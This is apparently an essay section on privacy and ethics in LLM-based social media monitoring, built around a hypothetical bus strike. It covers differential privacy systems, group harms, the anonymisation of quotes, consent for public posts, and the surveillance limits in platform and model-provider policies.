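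The privacy test is not very informative either. Liu and colleagues ran both systems 200 times on sets of about 100 invented conversations, and half of the runs included a sensitive conversation about health. They then tried to detect its presence from how closely any published summary resembled it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version. With 100 runs of each kind, scores can easily vary by 0.04 by chance, so the test barely separates the two systems. It also used $\varepsilon = 21$, at which the formal limit is a factor of more than a billion. Urania's proof and its resistance to the attack by Annamalai and colleagues are better reasons to trust it than this test.

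### Urania in use, and its successors

With enough data, the guarantee can be much stronger. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses Urania to study how people make images with Google's chatbot, Gemini. It analyses 2.1 million conversations in about 800 clusters and reports a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04 with $\delta = 0$, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%.

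Random sampling probably accounts for much of this, because each conversation had only a small chance of being in the study. If a study includes each conversation with probability $q$ and keeps the selection secret, a procedure with budget $\varepsilon$ has an effective budget of $\ln(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$. For example, if one conversation in 100 is included, an analysis with $\varepsilon = 1.6$ has an effective $\varepsilon$ of about 0.039. A monitor that collects every post about a bus strike gets no such reduction. If it published a single count with $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the noise would typically be about 35 posts, which is negligible in a count of 2.1 million but a quarter of the depot cluster's 140.

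The guarantee also limited what the researchers could learn. They could not read conversations to check the labels, and they describe their results as "directional". They could not tell whether a user had returned for a second conversation, so they could not study how people learn to use the tool.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a system developed with Google, takes a different approach for operators who know in advance what they want to ask. A model turns the operator's questions into table columns, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggested. SHIP then releases a table of invented rows whose totals and combinations roughly match the real data. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an AI agent using SHIP's table correctly answered 63.0% of factual questions about a set of chatbot conversations, compared with 6.0% with Urania's summaries.

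That comparison favours SHIP, because Urania was built for open-ended exploration and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they organised the correct answers into the same kind of three-level categories that SHIP uses. Loosening the privacy did not help SHIP, which scored 53.3% at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 58.7% at $\varepsilon = 10$, so noise was probably not its main source of error. Still, the gap between SHIP and Urania is large enough to suggest that a strike team with specific questions should start from a table instead of clusters.

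All these systems protect authors from people who read the results, but the operator normally still holds the raw data. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that also restricts the operator, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) give more detail in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. The system processes data inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer that run only approved code and let outsiders verify which code that is. This makes sense for private conversations that users send to a company, but an operator could collect public posts again outside the sealed area and read them there.

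### Why following people over time is expensive

Urania's privacy guarantee covers a single conversation, and the paper leaves protecting everything a user writes to future work. A monitor with the same kind of guarantee would protect each post separately, which is much less useful to someone who posts a lot.

Suppose the strike team publishes a report with a pure $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per post. Removing one post changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. Removing all 40 posts by the depot cluster's most active author takes 40 such steps, so the limit for that author is

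$$e^{40 \times 0.1} = e^{4} \approx 55$$

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular driver wrote 40 of the posts in the data, using an account that no longer exists. In the worst case, the report could raise that estimate to 36%, compared with 1.1% if the driver had written only one post. A real report would usually reveal far less, but the definition guarantees only these limits, which are weakest for the most active organisers.

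Repeated reports make this worse because their privacy budgets add up. If each of 12 weekly reports covers all the posts so far, an author who wrote all 40 posts in the first week appears in every report, and the bound on $\varepsilon$ reaches 12 × 4 = 48. The corresponding factor is about 7 followed by 20 zeros, which offers no protection. If the same author spread the posts evenly over the 12 weeks, the bound would be 26, which offers little more.

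The team can avoid most of this by covering only new posts in each report, so that each post counts once and the author's bound stays at 4. The team can still add up the published weekly figures to get a running total without weakening privacy further. But each weekly count has noise of around 14 posts, and after 12 weeks the noise in the running total is typically around 49. That would hide most of the picket's early growth, from 5 posts a week to 28.

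The usual remedy is to cap the number of posts the team uses from each author. With a cap of five for the whole study, no author's bound would exceed 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, a factor of 1.65. The depot cluster would shrink from 140 posts to at most 105, because the team would drop at least 35 of the most active author's posts. If the team kept each author's first five posts, it would also lose the later ones, so someone who complained about delays in the first two weeks and joined the picket in week 7 would appear only as a frustrated passenger.

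A quota of one post per author per week would catch that change, but the bound would rise to 1.2 after 12 weeks (a factor of 3.3) and 5.2 after a year (a factor of 181). If a monitor has no end date, its operator must keep making the reports noisier, or the guarantee will eventually become meaningless.

Instead of discarding posts, an operator can reduce their weight, as Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, does in a system called DP-SPIN. The system scores each post against a fixed list of concepts, adds up each author's scores in a list $z$, and shrinks the list if its total exceeds a cap $B$:

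$$\mathrm{Clip}_B(z) = \frac{B\,z}{\max\{B,\ \lVert z \rVert_1\}}$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the author's scores. If the author wrote 40 posts, each with a total score of 1, and the cap is 1, each post counts for one-fortieth, and the author has no more influence than someone who posted once. This arguably improves a study of public opinion even without the privacy benefit, since it stops a few accounts that post often from dominating the results.

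DP-SPIN's fixed concepts also make it possible to compare weeks. Razeghi points out that Urania forms new clusters in each analysis, so a cluster in one report may have no counterpart in the next, whereas a concept such as "picketing" means the same thing every time. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews with a cap of 1, the better versions of DP-SPIN kept nearly all the weight of the ten largest concepts, which are the easiest to keep. A concept missing from the fixed list can't appear at all. When Razeghi added artificial records about a concept on the list, the system seldom reported the concept until there were enough records.

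Individual paths through topics are even harder to protect, because a long path may be nearly unique. Chen and colleagues used SHIP to record the order in which each conversation moved between topics. Even with $\varepsilon = 10$, the released table had too many short paths and did not recover the long ones. A strike team that wanted to publish how people moved from complaining about fares to joining a picket would have the same problem.

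### The first few posts about something new

New topics are where privacy and early warning conflict most directly. When Urania builds its keyword list from private conversations, a word gets in only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold:

$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon'} \ln\!\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon'} + 2\delta' - 1}{(e^{\varepsilon'} + 1)\,\delta'}\right) \right\rceil, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{k}, \quad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

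Each conversation can contribute at most $k$ words, and the outer brackets mean rounding up. With five words per conversation, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, the threshold is 66. A new word would need to appear in about 67 posts to have an even chance of getting onto the list.

A health agency looking for a new street name for fentanyl wants to find it much sooner. Carpenter and colleagues note that researchers can recognise a new slang term and start searching for it after a model finds only a few examples. Better engineering could lower the threshold somewhat, but a report that reliably changes when three people use a new word can't also conceal whether those three people posted. An agency that needs the early signal has to let some staff see the posts without added noise, and use differential privacy only for what it publishes.

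### When a private statistic harms a group

A fact about a large group barely depends on any one member, so differential privacy leaves it almost unchanged. Suppose 3,000 of the strike authors live in one district, and 900 of them (30%) support the picket, compared with 10% elsewhere in the city. Leaving out one supporter changes the figure from 30% to 29.98%. Adding noise of around 14 authors to the count changes it by about half a percentage point. Each author in the district has strong protection, but anyone who sees the results can still tell that the district is unusually sympathetic to the picket.

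The bus company might respond by cutting the district's evening services, or the police might send more patrols there. An employer might decide that applicants from the district are troublemakers, although 70% of the authors there did not support the picket. These harms also reach residents who never posted anything, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ would protect them.

This risk is more serious in drug monitoring. Carpenter and colleagues, who oppose profiling individuals, consider locating posts by state, county or city key to a warning system. They also argue that nobody can reliably tell from posts whether a given person uses opioids, since any post may be false. But police can use a map of opioid posts to decide where to make arrests as easily as a health department can use it to decide where to send naloxone. Outsiders may also come to think of a town on the map as a place for addicts.

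Google's image study ranks countries by what their users asked for, while giving each conversation a very strong privacy guarantee. Among countries with more than 100 conversations of the relevant kind, Bangladesh came first for requests to change clothing, at 35.2%, and seven of the top ten countries have Muslim majorities. The study's clusters include online shops changing the colour of clothes, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues say that the differences between countries could come from local trends, holidays or who had adopted the tool. A hostile writer could still present the ranking as evidence that men in these countries alter photographs of women. Tamkin and colleagues describe similar comparisons in Clio's reports, which cover how different language communities use Claude.

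Noise also does not correct a biased model. Dorn and colleagues found that the emotion model often mistakes African American Vernacular English for anger. If an operator used it to map "angry neighbourhoods", adding noise would protect each person who tweeted, but the operator would still be publishing a false claim about Black neighbourhoods.

Noise of around 14 authors hardly affects the count for a district with 3,000 authors, but it is nearly a quarter of the count for a congregation with 60. A small faith or language community is therefore more likely to be given a very inaccurate figure or left out of the report. Leaving it out protects its members from stigma, but the transport authority could then never learn that the last bus leaves before their evening service ends.

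### Do groups have a right to privacy?

Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot edited *Group Privacy* (2017), a collection of essays on this gap. Its central idea is that data analysis often aims at types of people instead of individuals, while privacy law and ethics mostly protect individuals. Floridi has compared most of us to sardines: the fishing net is there to catch the shoal, and no particular fish is the target. (Differential privacy researchers also use the term "group privacy", but for the unrelated calculation that gave the author of 40 posts a bound of 4.)

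Software makes the problem worse by creating groups that nobody chose to join. Members of a faith know they belong to it and may have leaders or organisations to object for them. The 22 authors in the depot cluster may not know one another, and they don't know a monitor has grouped them. Individual consent doesn't solve this, because a few hundred people who agree to a study can reveal the habits of thousands who resemble them.

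Scholars disagree about whether a group itself can hold a right to privacy or whether "group privacy" is shorthand for the interests its members share. The stronger claim is hard to apply to clusters, because someone would have to exercise the right and a cluster that changes every week has no one to do so. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to give an operator duties, because people in the district have an interest in not losing their bus service over a chart, whether or not the district has rights.

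The obvious objection is that research exists to establish facts about groups. Epidemiologists need to know which towns have the most overdoses, and campaigners need evidence that one district waits longer for its buses than another. Dorn and colleagues could show that an emotion model treated Black neighbourhoods unfairly only by comparing neighbourhoods. Groups that deserve scrutiny, such as a police force accused of violence or a company's senior managers, could also use a right to suppress group statistics.

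This is a strong objection to any general veto, but a much weaker defence of every particular figure, because an operator can usually choose how finely to divide people and what to compare. The strike team could show that support for the picket grew over 12 weeks without breaking the figures down by district or faith. With a system like SHIP, which can link any columns it creates, the simplest protection is to leave out the sensitive column.

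### Coarser maps and asking the people on them

When location is important, an operator can publish it less precisely. A city-wide figure for the strike would not single out any district, and a county figure for opioid posts would not single out a street. But people delivering naloxone need to know where to take it, and a county average can hide a cluster of deaths in one town. A coarser map can also spread a bad reputation over more people, most of whom have nothing to do with the problem. The country rankings in the image study show that even very large areas can attract a stereotype.

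Consulting the community before publication can bring out facts that are missing from the data. If the strike team showed its map to people in the sympathetic district, they might point out that the depot is there and that many drivers live nearby, which would explain the 30% without implying that the area is unusually militant. They might also ask the team to publish waiting times alongside the map. People who use drugs might know that police already patrol one of the places on an opioid map, and that making the map public would drive users away from the clinic there.

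It is often hard to know whom to consult. A residents' association worried about house prices may want to keep overdose figures quiet, while the families of people who died may want them published. Nobody can speak for a cluster that exists only in the operator's software. Consultation also depends on the operator wanting to avoid harm, and a security contractor has little reason to consult strikers about how it maps them.

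## Researchers' own rules: no identity inference, paraphrased quotes, limited release

Academic teams that study social media mostly protect the people they study with promises, usually made in a short ethics statement near the end of the paper. They seldom add noise to their results. Promises take little effort and need no special software, but they bind only the researchers who make them.

Some research teams promise to limit what they do with the posts. Carpenter and colleagues support monitoring of populations only. Rafiuddin and Sen, who built the C3T model, say more specifically that they do not try to identify users, infer private traits, link accounts across platforms or add identity information from other sources.

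Other promises limit what a team shares. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, removed usernames and metadata before analysing 112,698 posts about chatbots and mental health. Joh and colleagues withhold their immigration posts for privacy reasons. *Perceive, Refine, Reason* releases its software, hand-made annotations and aggregate statistics, but not the politicians' photographs. Where a platform restricts copying, Rafiuddin and Sen release only post IDs, labels and scripts for rebuilding the conversations. They also paraphrase the posts they use as examples.

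### Whom each promise restrains

| Promise | Reader | Operator | Re-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor populations only | Sees totals | Could still look up individuals | Can ignore the promise |
| Do not identify people, infer private traits or link accounts | Can still try it on any post the paper quotes | Could break the promise unnoticed | Can ignore the promise |
| Remove usernames | Can search for quoted posts | Can search for any stored post | Can search for any post the team shares |
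| Paraphrase quotations | Has more trouble finding the original | Still has the original | Can collect the original independently |
| Share post IDs instead of posts | Sees no text without looking it up | Still has the posts | Can recover posts that are still online |
| Withhold the posts | Cannot see them | Still has them | Has to collect new ones |

A written promise has some value even though outsiders can't check whether the researchers keep it, but it doesn't bind anyone else who copies their method. A university team that has ruled out naming individuals will find it harder to agree to a police request for names a year later, and colleagues can hold the team to its promise.

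A published method can be very easy to copy. Carpenter and colleagues released their code and say the approach could easily be applied to other rare topics. They prompt the model to judge whether each tweet refers to opioid use. Someone else could replace the reference to opioid use with "calling in sick during the bus strike", run the code on posts from 22 accounts and sort the answers by account.

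Joh and colleagues released no posts, but they name the models they used, print several of their instructions and describe the method as a replicable template. The contractor in the bus strike would need little else to use it. Withholding the posts protects the people who wrote about immigration in 2023, because anyone reusing the method would have to find those posts again, but it doesn't protect people whose posts someone collects later.

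*Perceive, Refine, Reason* warns of misuse against private individuals, yet its researchers release the software and withhold photographs that elected officials had published themselves. Releasing the software is good scientific practice because other researchers can check it. Withholding the photographs protects any bystanders in them, but the officials have little need of that protection.

### Finding a quoted post

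Removing a username does little to protect someone if a search for their quoted post still identifies them. In *Don't quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) tested this on Twitter studies listed in the medical database PubMed for 2015 and 2016. Seventy-two percent of the articles quoted at least one tweet, and searching for the quoted words led to the person who wrote them 84% of the time. Twenty-one percent of the articles included a username.

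Researchers now seem to print fewer usernames, but many still quote users word for word. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* (2024) reviewed 108 health studies and found usernames or pseudonyms in only four. Of the 76 studies that included users' own writing, 52 used only verbatim quotes, and 17 of those reported taking any step to hide users' identities. The two reviews cover different kinds of study, so the comparison is rough.

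Li and colleagues describe their data as fully anonymised, but their appendix reproduces four posts under the heading "Original post", and two of the writers describe their own disability or disorder. If the wording is unchanged, a search could lead to the writers' accounts. The team's software also stored a supporting quotation with each set of labels, so the working database carries the same risk. Carpenter and colleagues say that they slightly modified or shortened some of the tweets they print, which may leave enough of the original wording to find them.

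Researchers can have good reasons to quote people exactly. *A content analysis on the perceptions of LGBTQ+ (centred) health care* (2022) argues that paraphrasing replaces users' words with the researcher's interpretation, and that quoting only people who consent would bias the selection. The researchers replaced usernames with hashtags. They accepted that a search might still lead to someone's public profile, because a person's online identity may not match their offline one.

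The argument about interpretation is good, especially for a group that others have often spoken for. The argument about profiles is weaker. Many people post under their real names, and language models can sometimes identify those who don't. A paper can also link the writer of a post to a particular group for the first time, and that link remains after the writer deletes the post.

### Does paraphrasing work?

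Paraphrasing works only if researchers do it thoroughly and then test it. *A Content Analysis of Indoor Tanning Twitter Chatter During COVID-19 Shutdowns* (2024) rewrote each tweet it used, then searched for the new version to confirm that the original did not appear. Few teams seem to run this search, although it takes only a few minutes per quotation.

*Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (2022) tested whether the sources of 22 research reports based on Reddit posts could be found using Google, Reddit's own search and a separate Reddit search service. Searches found sources for all three reports that quoted posts verbatim and for 11 of the 19 that reworded them. The sample is small, but it suggests that changing a few words is not enough to hide a source.

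Details around a quotation can also reveal who wrote it. The same study describes a 1990s paper that hid the names of people in a sexual abuse forum but gave the forum's name and the date and time of the posts. Later, researchers released Facebook data on students at an unnamed American college, and the privacy scholar Michael Zimmer identified it as Harvard from their public descriptions. A team that paraphrases a post should therefore also leave out its exact time and, for a small forum, the forum's name.

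Embeddings probably make paraphrasing less effective than these tests suggest. Suppose the strike team rewrites "Depot gate again tomorrow, bring coffee" as "Back outside the garage in the morning, someone fetch hot drinks". A keyword search for the new version would find nothing useful, but the contractor could compare its embedding with those of the 60,000 strike posts. Few other posts are about hot drinks outside a bus garage, so the original would probably be among the closest matches.

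Disguising a quotation more heavily would also change its meaning, making it less useful as evidence. In 20 of the 108 health studies, the researchers avoided quotations entirely and gave only aggregate analysis or composite accounts, which combine details from several people. A composite is much harder to trace, but readers can't use it to check whether a cluster's label fits the posts in it. The strike team could let an outside reviewer read a sample of the real posts under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the reviewer's error count.

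Deleted posts need a separate rule. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* (2021), a systematic review, notes that deleting a post might mean the writer has withdrawn consent for its use. It suggests checking just before publication that every quoted post is still online, and removing any that are not. This check does not help people who delete their posts after the paper is published.

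### What a post ID gives away

A post ID is the number or address that a platform assigns to a post. If a team shares only IDs, other researchers have to request the posts from the platform, which will not return any that users have deleted or made private. Sharing IDs therefore respects later deletions much better than sharing the posts themselves.

While a post is still public, though, its ID leads to the full text, the time it was posted and the account that wrote it. On Bluesky, a post's address contains the author's permanent identifier. Someone interested in only a few dozen posts can open them one by one in a browser. An honest researcher who needs all the posts may have more trouble, because Twitter restricted access to public posts in 2023.

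A tweet's ID can also remain useful after the tweet is deleted. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, offers copies of a random 1% sample of tweets as people posted them. Carpenter and colleagues used its file for September 2022, which contains about 100 million tweets. If a tweet in that file has since disappeared from the platform, its ID should still be enough to find the archived copy.

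The labels released with post IDs can do more harm than the posts themselves. Rafiuddin and Sen's categories include toxic attacks, sarcasm and attempts to derail a conversation, and their data also record which earlier message probably drove each reply's tone. Anyone who rebuilds the conversations can attach these judgements to accounts. Some labels of this kind will be wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' printed examples, the model labelled a post complaining about a singer's lyrics "conduct disorders". If that label were released with the post's ID, it could become a false claim about the writer's mental health.

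A safer release would drop the IDs and share totals, or attach labels to invented posts. The strike team could publish how many posts in each cluster the model got wrong without saying which ones. Other researchers could then correct the totals, though they couldn't retrain or compare models on the same examples.

### Does posting in public permit study?

Many researchers treat public posts as open to study without consent. Joh and colleagues say they did not seek consent because the posts were public. Chou and colleagues assume that Bluesky users know their posts are public and that the posts therefore raise no privacy concerns, but they acknowledge that users might not expect researchers to use their posts.

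The ethics board at Li and colleagues' university exempted their study because it reused publicly available, "pseudo-anonymous" data. The researchers behind the tanning study say it needed no approval because it did not meet the definition of research on human participants.

An exemption mostly reflects how US rules classify research, not whether a study is harmless. The rules focus on studies in which researchers interact with people or obtain identifiable private information, and they exempt much of the secondary research that uses public information. Under these rules, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board that reviewed the bus-strike monitor in full would therefore still have no duty to consider what a contractor might do with the code.

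*A thematic analysis of UK COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy discussions on Twitter* (2025) makes a more careful case for using public posts. The researchers relied on British Psychological Society guidance, which allows observation without permission where people probably don't expect privacy. They counted a tweet as public only if anyone could read it without logging in, and analysed only replies to 14 posts. They judged that asking for consent would have been impractical and possibly intrusive.

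Asking people to take part would be difficult. The strike team would have to contact 9,000 people, and those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused or never replied. Some would be alarmed to learn that a university had noticed them. But this difficulty does not show that people would have agreed. *Ethical issues in using the internet to engage participants* (2018), a review of family and child research, concludes that users are unlikely to intend or expect researchers to use their information, even though platforms usually warn in their terms that it may become public.

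The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposes a different test, contextual integrity, under which sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. She considers who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, patients tell doctors about their illnesses on the understanding that the doctors will not tell the patients' employers.

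Under this test, using a public post can still be wrong. Another driver reading Author 0417's message about coffee at the depot gate fits the setting in which it was posted. If the contractor adds 0417's real name and sends the message to the bus company, it reaches an employer who can punish 0417, and 0417 did not agree to that by posting. A university counting the post among 60,000 others falls somewhere between these two cases.

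The test is harder to apply to new practices, because people have not yet settled on norms for them. Nissenbaum accepts that a flow of information that breaks existing expectations may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral values better than the old one did. A health agency that reads a drug forum to warn users about a contaminated supply has a good case under this rule, since people in the forum already share such warnings, but police who read the same posts to find people to arrest do not. Reasonable people could still disagree about the university.

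### What users expect

Surveys partly support both sides. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes (2018) asked 268 Twitter users about research that uses tweets. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers also varied with the study's purpose and who ran it. In a British survey, Matthew Williams, Pete Burnap and Luke Sloan (2017) found that users worried less about universities than about governments or companies, but a large majority expected researchers to ask before publishing their posts.

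Interview studies in the 2021 review of text mining found similar views. Some participants said that researchers needed no permission if they kept people anonymous, and one distinguished statistical analysis from quoting a post directly. Neither survey used a random sample of users, so the exact percentages matter little. Together, the surveys and interviews suggest that people mind being counted much less than being quoted or named, which favours monitors that publish only totals. They do not settle whether people mind an operator keeping their whole posting history.

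In the 2019 edition of its ethical guidelines, the Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly body, asks researchers to reconsider the risks at each stage, from collection to publication, instead of deciding once whether the data are public. A team that can't ask everyone for consent can still ask the few people it wants to quote. In an earlier edition, the association advised that researchers owe more protection to people who are more vulnerable. By that standard, the strike team could reasonably quote a complaint about a late bus but should ask before quoting anyone on the picket. The association can't enforce its advice.

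### The Bluesky data set

The disagreement became very public in November 2024, when Daniel van Strien, who worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, published one million Bluesky posts for machine-learning research. The posts came from the platform's open stream and included account identifiers. After many users objected, he removed the posts and apologised for failing to respect transparency and consent. Other people soon uploaded larger collections, including one of two million posts. Some apparently did so to provoke the users who had complained.

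The users reasonably objected to the lack of consent, though defenders of the collection were right that Bluesky lets anyone read its stream. Contextual integrity helps explain the users' anger. Many thought they were talking to other users, then learned that someone had packaged their conversations to train software.

Nine months later, Chou and colleagues collected about 1,600 times as many posts from the same platform. They did not publish the posts, and they sent only the text, without names or pictures, to the companies whose models they tested. This is better for users than a public file. But people can object only to collections they know about, and few Bluesky users could have known about this one. The team also plans to release its collection software, which would let others build a similar collection.

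Chou and colleagues analysed only 3,306 of the 1.6 billion posts. They needed to search widely because they wanted rare examples such as threats, and they hope eventually to scan the whole platform. Still, a rule about what to collect and when to delete it would restrain an operator more than a promise about how the posts will be used. If the strike team kept only the posts it needed to check its results and deleted the rest when the study ended, nobody could later take the deleted posts from its files and misuse them.

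### Why publish such methods at all?

The usual argument for publishing is that governments and vendors do not need academic papers. ICE was paying for social media monitoring in 2020, and the developers of the Chinese "Qianyue" tool used a free language model. Li and colleagues collected the posts they studied through Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring service. Joh and colleagues probably would not have delayed any agency by keeping their immigration study secret.

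This argument is convincing for large agencies but less so for small re-users. A company with an $8 million contract can hire engineers, but a bus company's security contractor, or someone looking for a former partner, may depend on free, ready-to-run software. Not having such software is becoming less of an obstacle, because people can ask a language model to write or repair the code.

Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Carpenter and colleagues could compare their models only with lists of drug words, because the teams behind several earlier opioid detectors had released neither their code nor their training data. Annamalai and colleagues could attack a copy of Clio because Anthropic had published its design and instructions. By contrast, nobody outside ICE and its contractors can measure how often their system flags a harmless person. If researchers stopped publishing, outsiders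 could not test most of the remaining tools.

Publication can also warn people. Lee and colleagues caution that campaigns could use political views inferred from ordinary posts for targeted manipulation. If the researchers had not published, political consultants could still have discovered the method, but the people being targeted would have known less about it.

Computer security researchers use a similar argument when they publish software flaws, but the comparison is imperfect. They usually tell the manufacturer first, so it can repair the flaw before many attackers learn of it. A post from 2015 that reveals its writer's job and home town has no equivalent fix. The writer could delete it, if they remember it exists, but copies may remain in archives and research collections.

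Whether researchers should release their software therefore depends on what it does. For the bus strike, the team could publish its clustering code, model instructions and error rates, with a few hundred invented posts for testing, and leave out any script that ranks authors. Leaving out that script would offer little protection, because a competent contractor could write it in an afternoon, but other researchers would lose little without it. The case for withholding working code is stronger when the code only matches accounts or names their owners, because describing the results is enough to warn people that this is possible.

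## Platform terms, model providers' policies and law

A research team can abandon its own promises at any time, but contracts and laws are harder to escape because someone else can enforce them. A platform can cut off an operator's access to data, a model provider can close the operator's account, and a regulator or court can impose a penalty. But each must first find out what the operator is doing, and a harmful monitoring tool can look much like a harmless one from the outside.

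### How Geofeedia lost its data

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, let customers search social media posts by location and sold the service to police. On October 11, 2016, the ACLU published records of how the company marketed itself to police. According to Fortune (2016), the ACLU reported that police had used data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram to track protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, and Baltimore. Twitter suspended Geofeedia's access the same day. Facebook and Instagram had already ended the company's access on September 19, Digital Trends (2016) reported.

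According to *Firm linked to social media surveillance loses data access* (2016), Facebook complained that Geofeedia had broken the terms for using Facebook's API. The posts were public, as a Facebook spokesperson pointed out, but the API had given Geofeedia a ranked feed of posts about a chosen hashtag, event or place, which is far more convenient than searching by hand. Geofeedia laid off about half its staff within weeks of losing access.

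The platforms had been slow to notice the problem. According to an ACLU account quoted in International Business Times' *Social Media Surveillance Tools* (2016), Twitter added contract terms against surveillance in February 2016. On July 11, five months later, Geofeedia was still advertising its product as a way to monitor protests, and Twitter sent a cease-and-desist letter only after learning of this.

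Facebook and Instagram later explicitly banned developers from using their data in surveillance tools. IBTimes UK's *Facebook and Instagram forbid developers from using their data for surveillance* quotes a Facebook executive who said the aim was to make the existing policy explicit.

### What the platforms forbid now

X's *Developer Agreement* (2025) bars developers from using the platform's posts for surveillance, for monitoring protests or community meetings, or for profiling people by traits such as health, politics or trade union membership, unless X approves in writing. A vendor that passes posts to government customers must tell X who they are, and must not supply an agency whose primary function includes surveillance or gathering intelligence. This last rule might not cover ICE, which could argue that its primary function is enforcing immigration law.

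X sounds stricter in its *Restricted use cases*, where it prohibits surveillance by any entity, "Period", and does not mention written approval. It also tells developers never to infer a user's sensitive traits. Developers may analyse posts in aggregate if they store no personal data, such as user IDs.

These rules would apply to the university's bus-strike monitor as well as the contractor's. Developers may not monitor events such as pickets without approval. The team also stores author identifiers, so it can't rely on the allowance for aggregate analysis. It would have to ask X for permission, and X can end a developer's access for any reason.

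The contractor would break more of the rules. To match accounts with the bus company's staff list, it would need each person's consent, or it would have to rely only on information that people would expect it to use that way. Strikers would be surprised to have their accounts matched with the list, and X tells developers not to make matches that would surprise the user.

X has fairly strong powers to enforce these terms. Under its *Developer Policy*, a developer must describe its planned use in advance, the description is binding, and X may monitor how the developer uses the API. X can also audit a developer's records, normally no more than once a year, and demand proof of deletion after X ends a contract. Unlike an aggregation threshold, an audit could cover the posts an operator has stored. But X decides whether to use these powers, and the people who wrote the posts probably can't force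 it to, because they are not parties to the contract.

Meta defines surveillance more broadly, to include any processing of its data about people, places, groups or events for law enforcement or national security. Even a police department's count of posts about a picket would qualify. Meta also forbids developers to sell its data, undo anonymisation or build user profiles without consent, and it can audit developers.

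Reddit set similar limits in May 2024 for companies that license its posts. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* reports that these companies may not identify users, run background checks, conduct government surveillance or help police do any of this. According to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024), they also may not use posts that users have deleted.

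Bluesky has much less control because its network is open by design. Its *Terms of Service* cover its own app but not other apps on the network. Under its *Developer Guidelines*, a developer who ignores known violations may lose access to services that Bluesky runs. In 2025, the company proposed a way for users to signal whether they accept uses such as AI training and archiving, though operators could ignore the signal. Business Ghana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training* quotes Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, telling alarmed users that AI companies were already scraping their posts, since everything on Bluesky is "public like a website is public".

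### Scraping and resold posts

Developer terms bind only those who agree to them, usually in exchange for API access, and someone who scrapes public pages may not have agreed to any terms. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. In an earlier case between LinkedIn and the analytics firm hiQ, a federal appeals court concluded that scraping public pages probably does not break the main US law against hacking. HiQ eventually lost because it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which it had accepted.

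A platform can put posts behind a login and block automated visitors. These barriers also shut out honest researchers, and they don't stop all scraping. Joh and colleagues, for example, paid a commercial scraping service for the X posts they used. In October 2025, Reddit sued several companies, accusing them of taking its posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit itself.

A vendor with official access may also call surveillance something else. In 2020, The Intercept reported that Dataminr, a Twitter partner with access to the full stream of public tweets, had sent alerts to police about the protests over George Floyd's murder. Dataminr said it was supplying breaking news, and Twitter defended the use of its data for news alerts. Some of the alerts were probably useful for directing traffic or ambulances, but police get the same information from an alert about where a crowd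 is gathering whether it is called news or surveillance.

### What model providers forbid

The companies that sell access to the best language models also forbid much of what the contractor wants to do. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists as effective from November 12, 2026, customers may not track a person without consent by monitoring their online activities or associations. This covers stored posts as well as live ones. Customers also may not unmask pseudonymous users to harass, surveil or harm them, or use Claude to build tools for prohibited surveillance. Anthropic allows aggregated or anonymised analysis that does not serve these purposes.

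The university's published chart would be acceptable under this policy, but its work on individual authors is harder to classify. Anthropic's support page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* includes monitoring individuals' online activities "without notification or consent" among its examples of forbidden surveillance. Joh and colleagues came close to this when they tracked individual accounts, although they were interested in the averages.

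OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers from classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. Read literally, this rule would prohibit the experiment in which Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o guess people's politics, even though they published it as a warning. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, so a researcher could ask for one.

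Both companies also make exceptions for governments. OpenAI requires its approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use, and it applies principles published on July 8, 2026, alongside its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Under these principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and inferring identifiable people's sensitive traits in order to disadvantage them. The principles leave room for intelligence operations and investigations.

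An agency could argue that a programme like ICE's is authorised and constrained. Officials approved it, the contractor may use only public material, and the stated purpose is to protect staff. Sending agents to a critic's house over an email would be easier to recognise as retaliation, but OpenAI would have to learn of the visit and connect it to the use of its model.

Anthropic may also negotiate different terms with a government customer if it considers the safeguards adequate. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company might allow, but keeps the ban on domestic surveillance.

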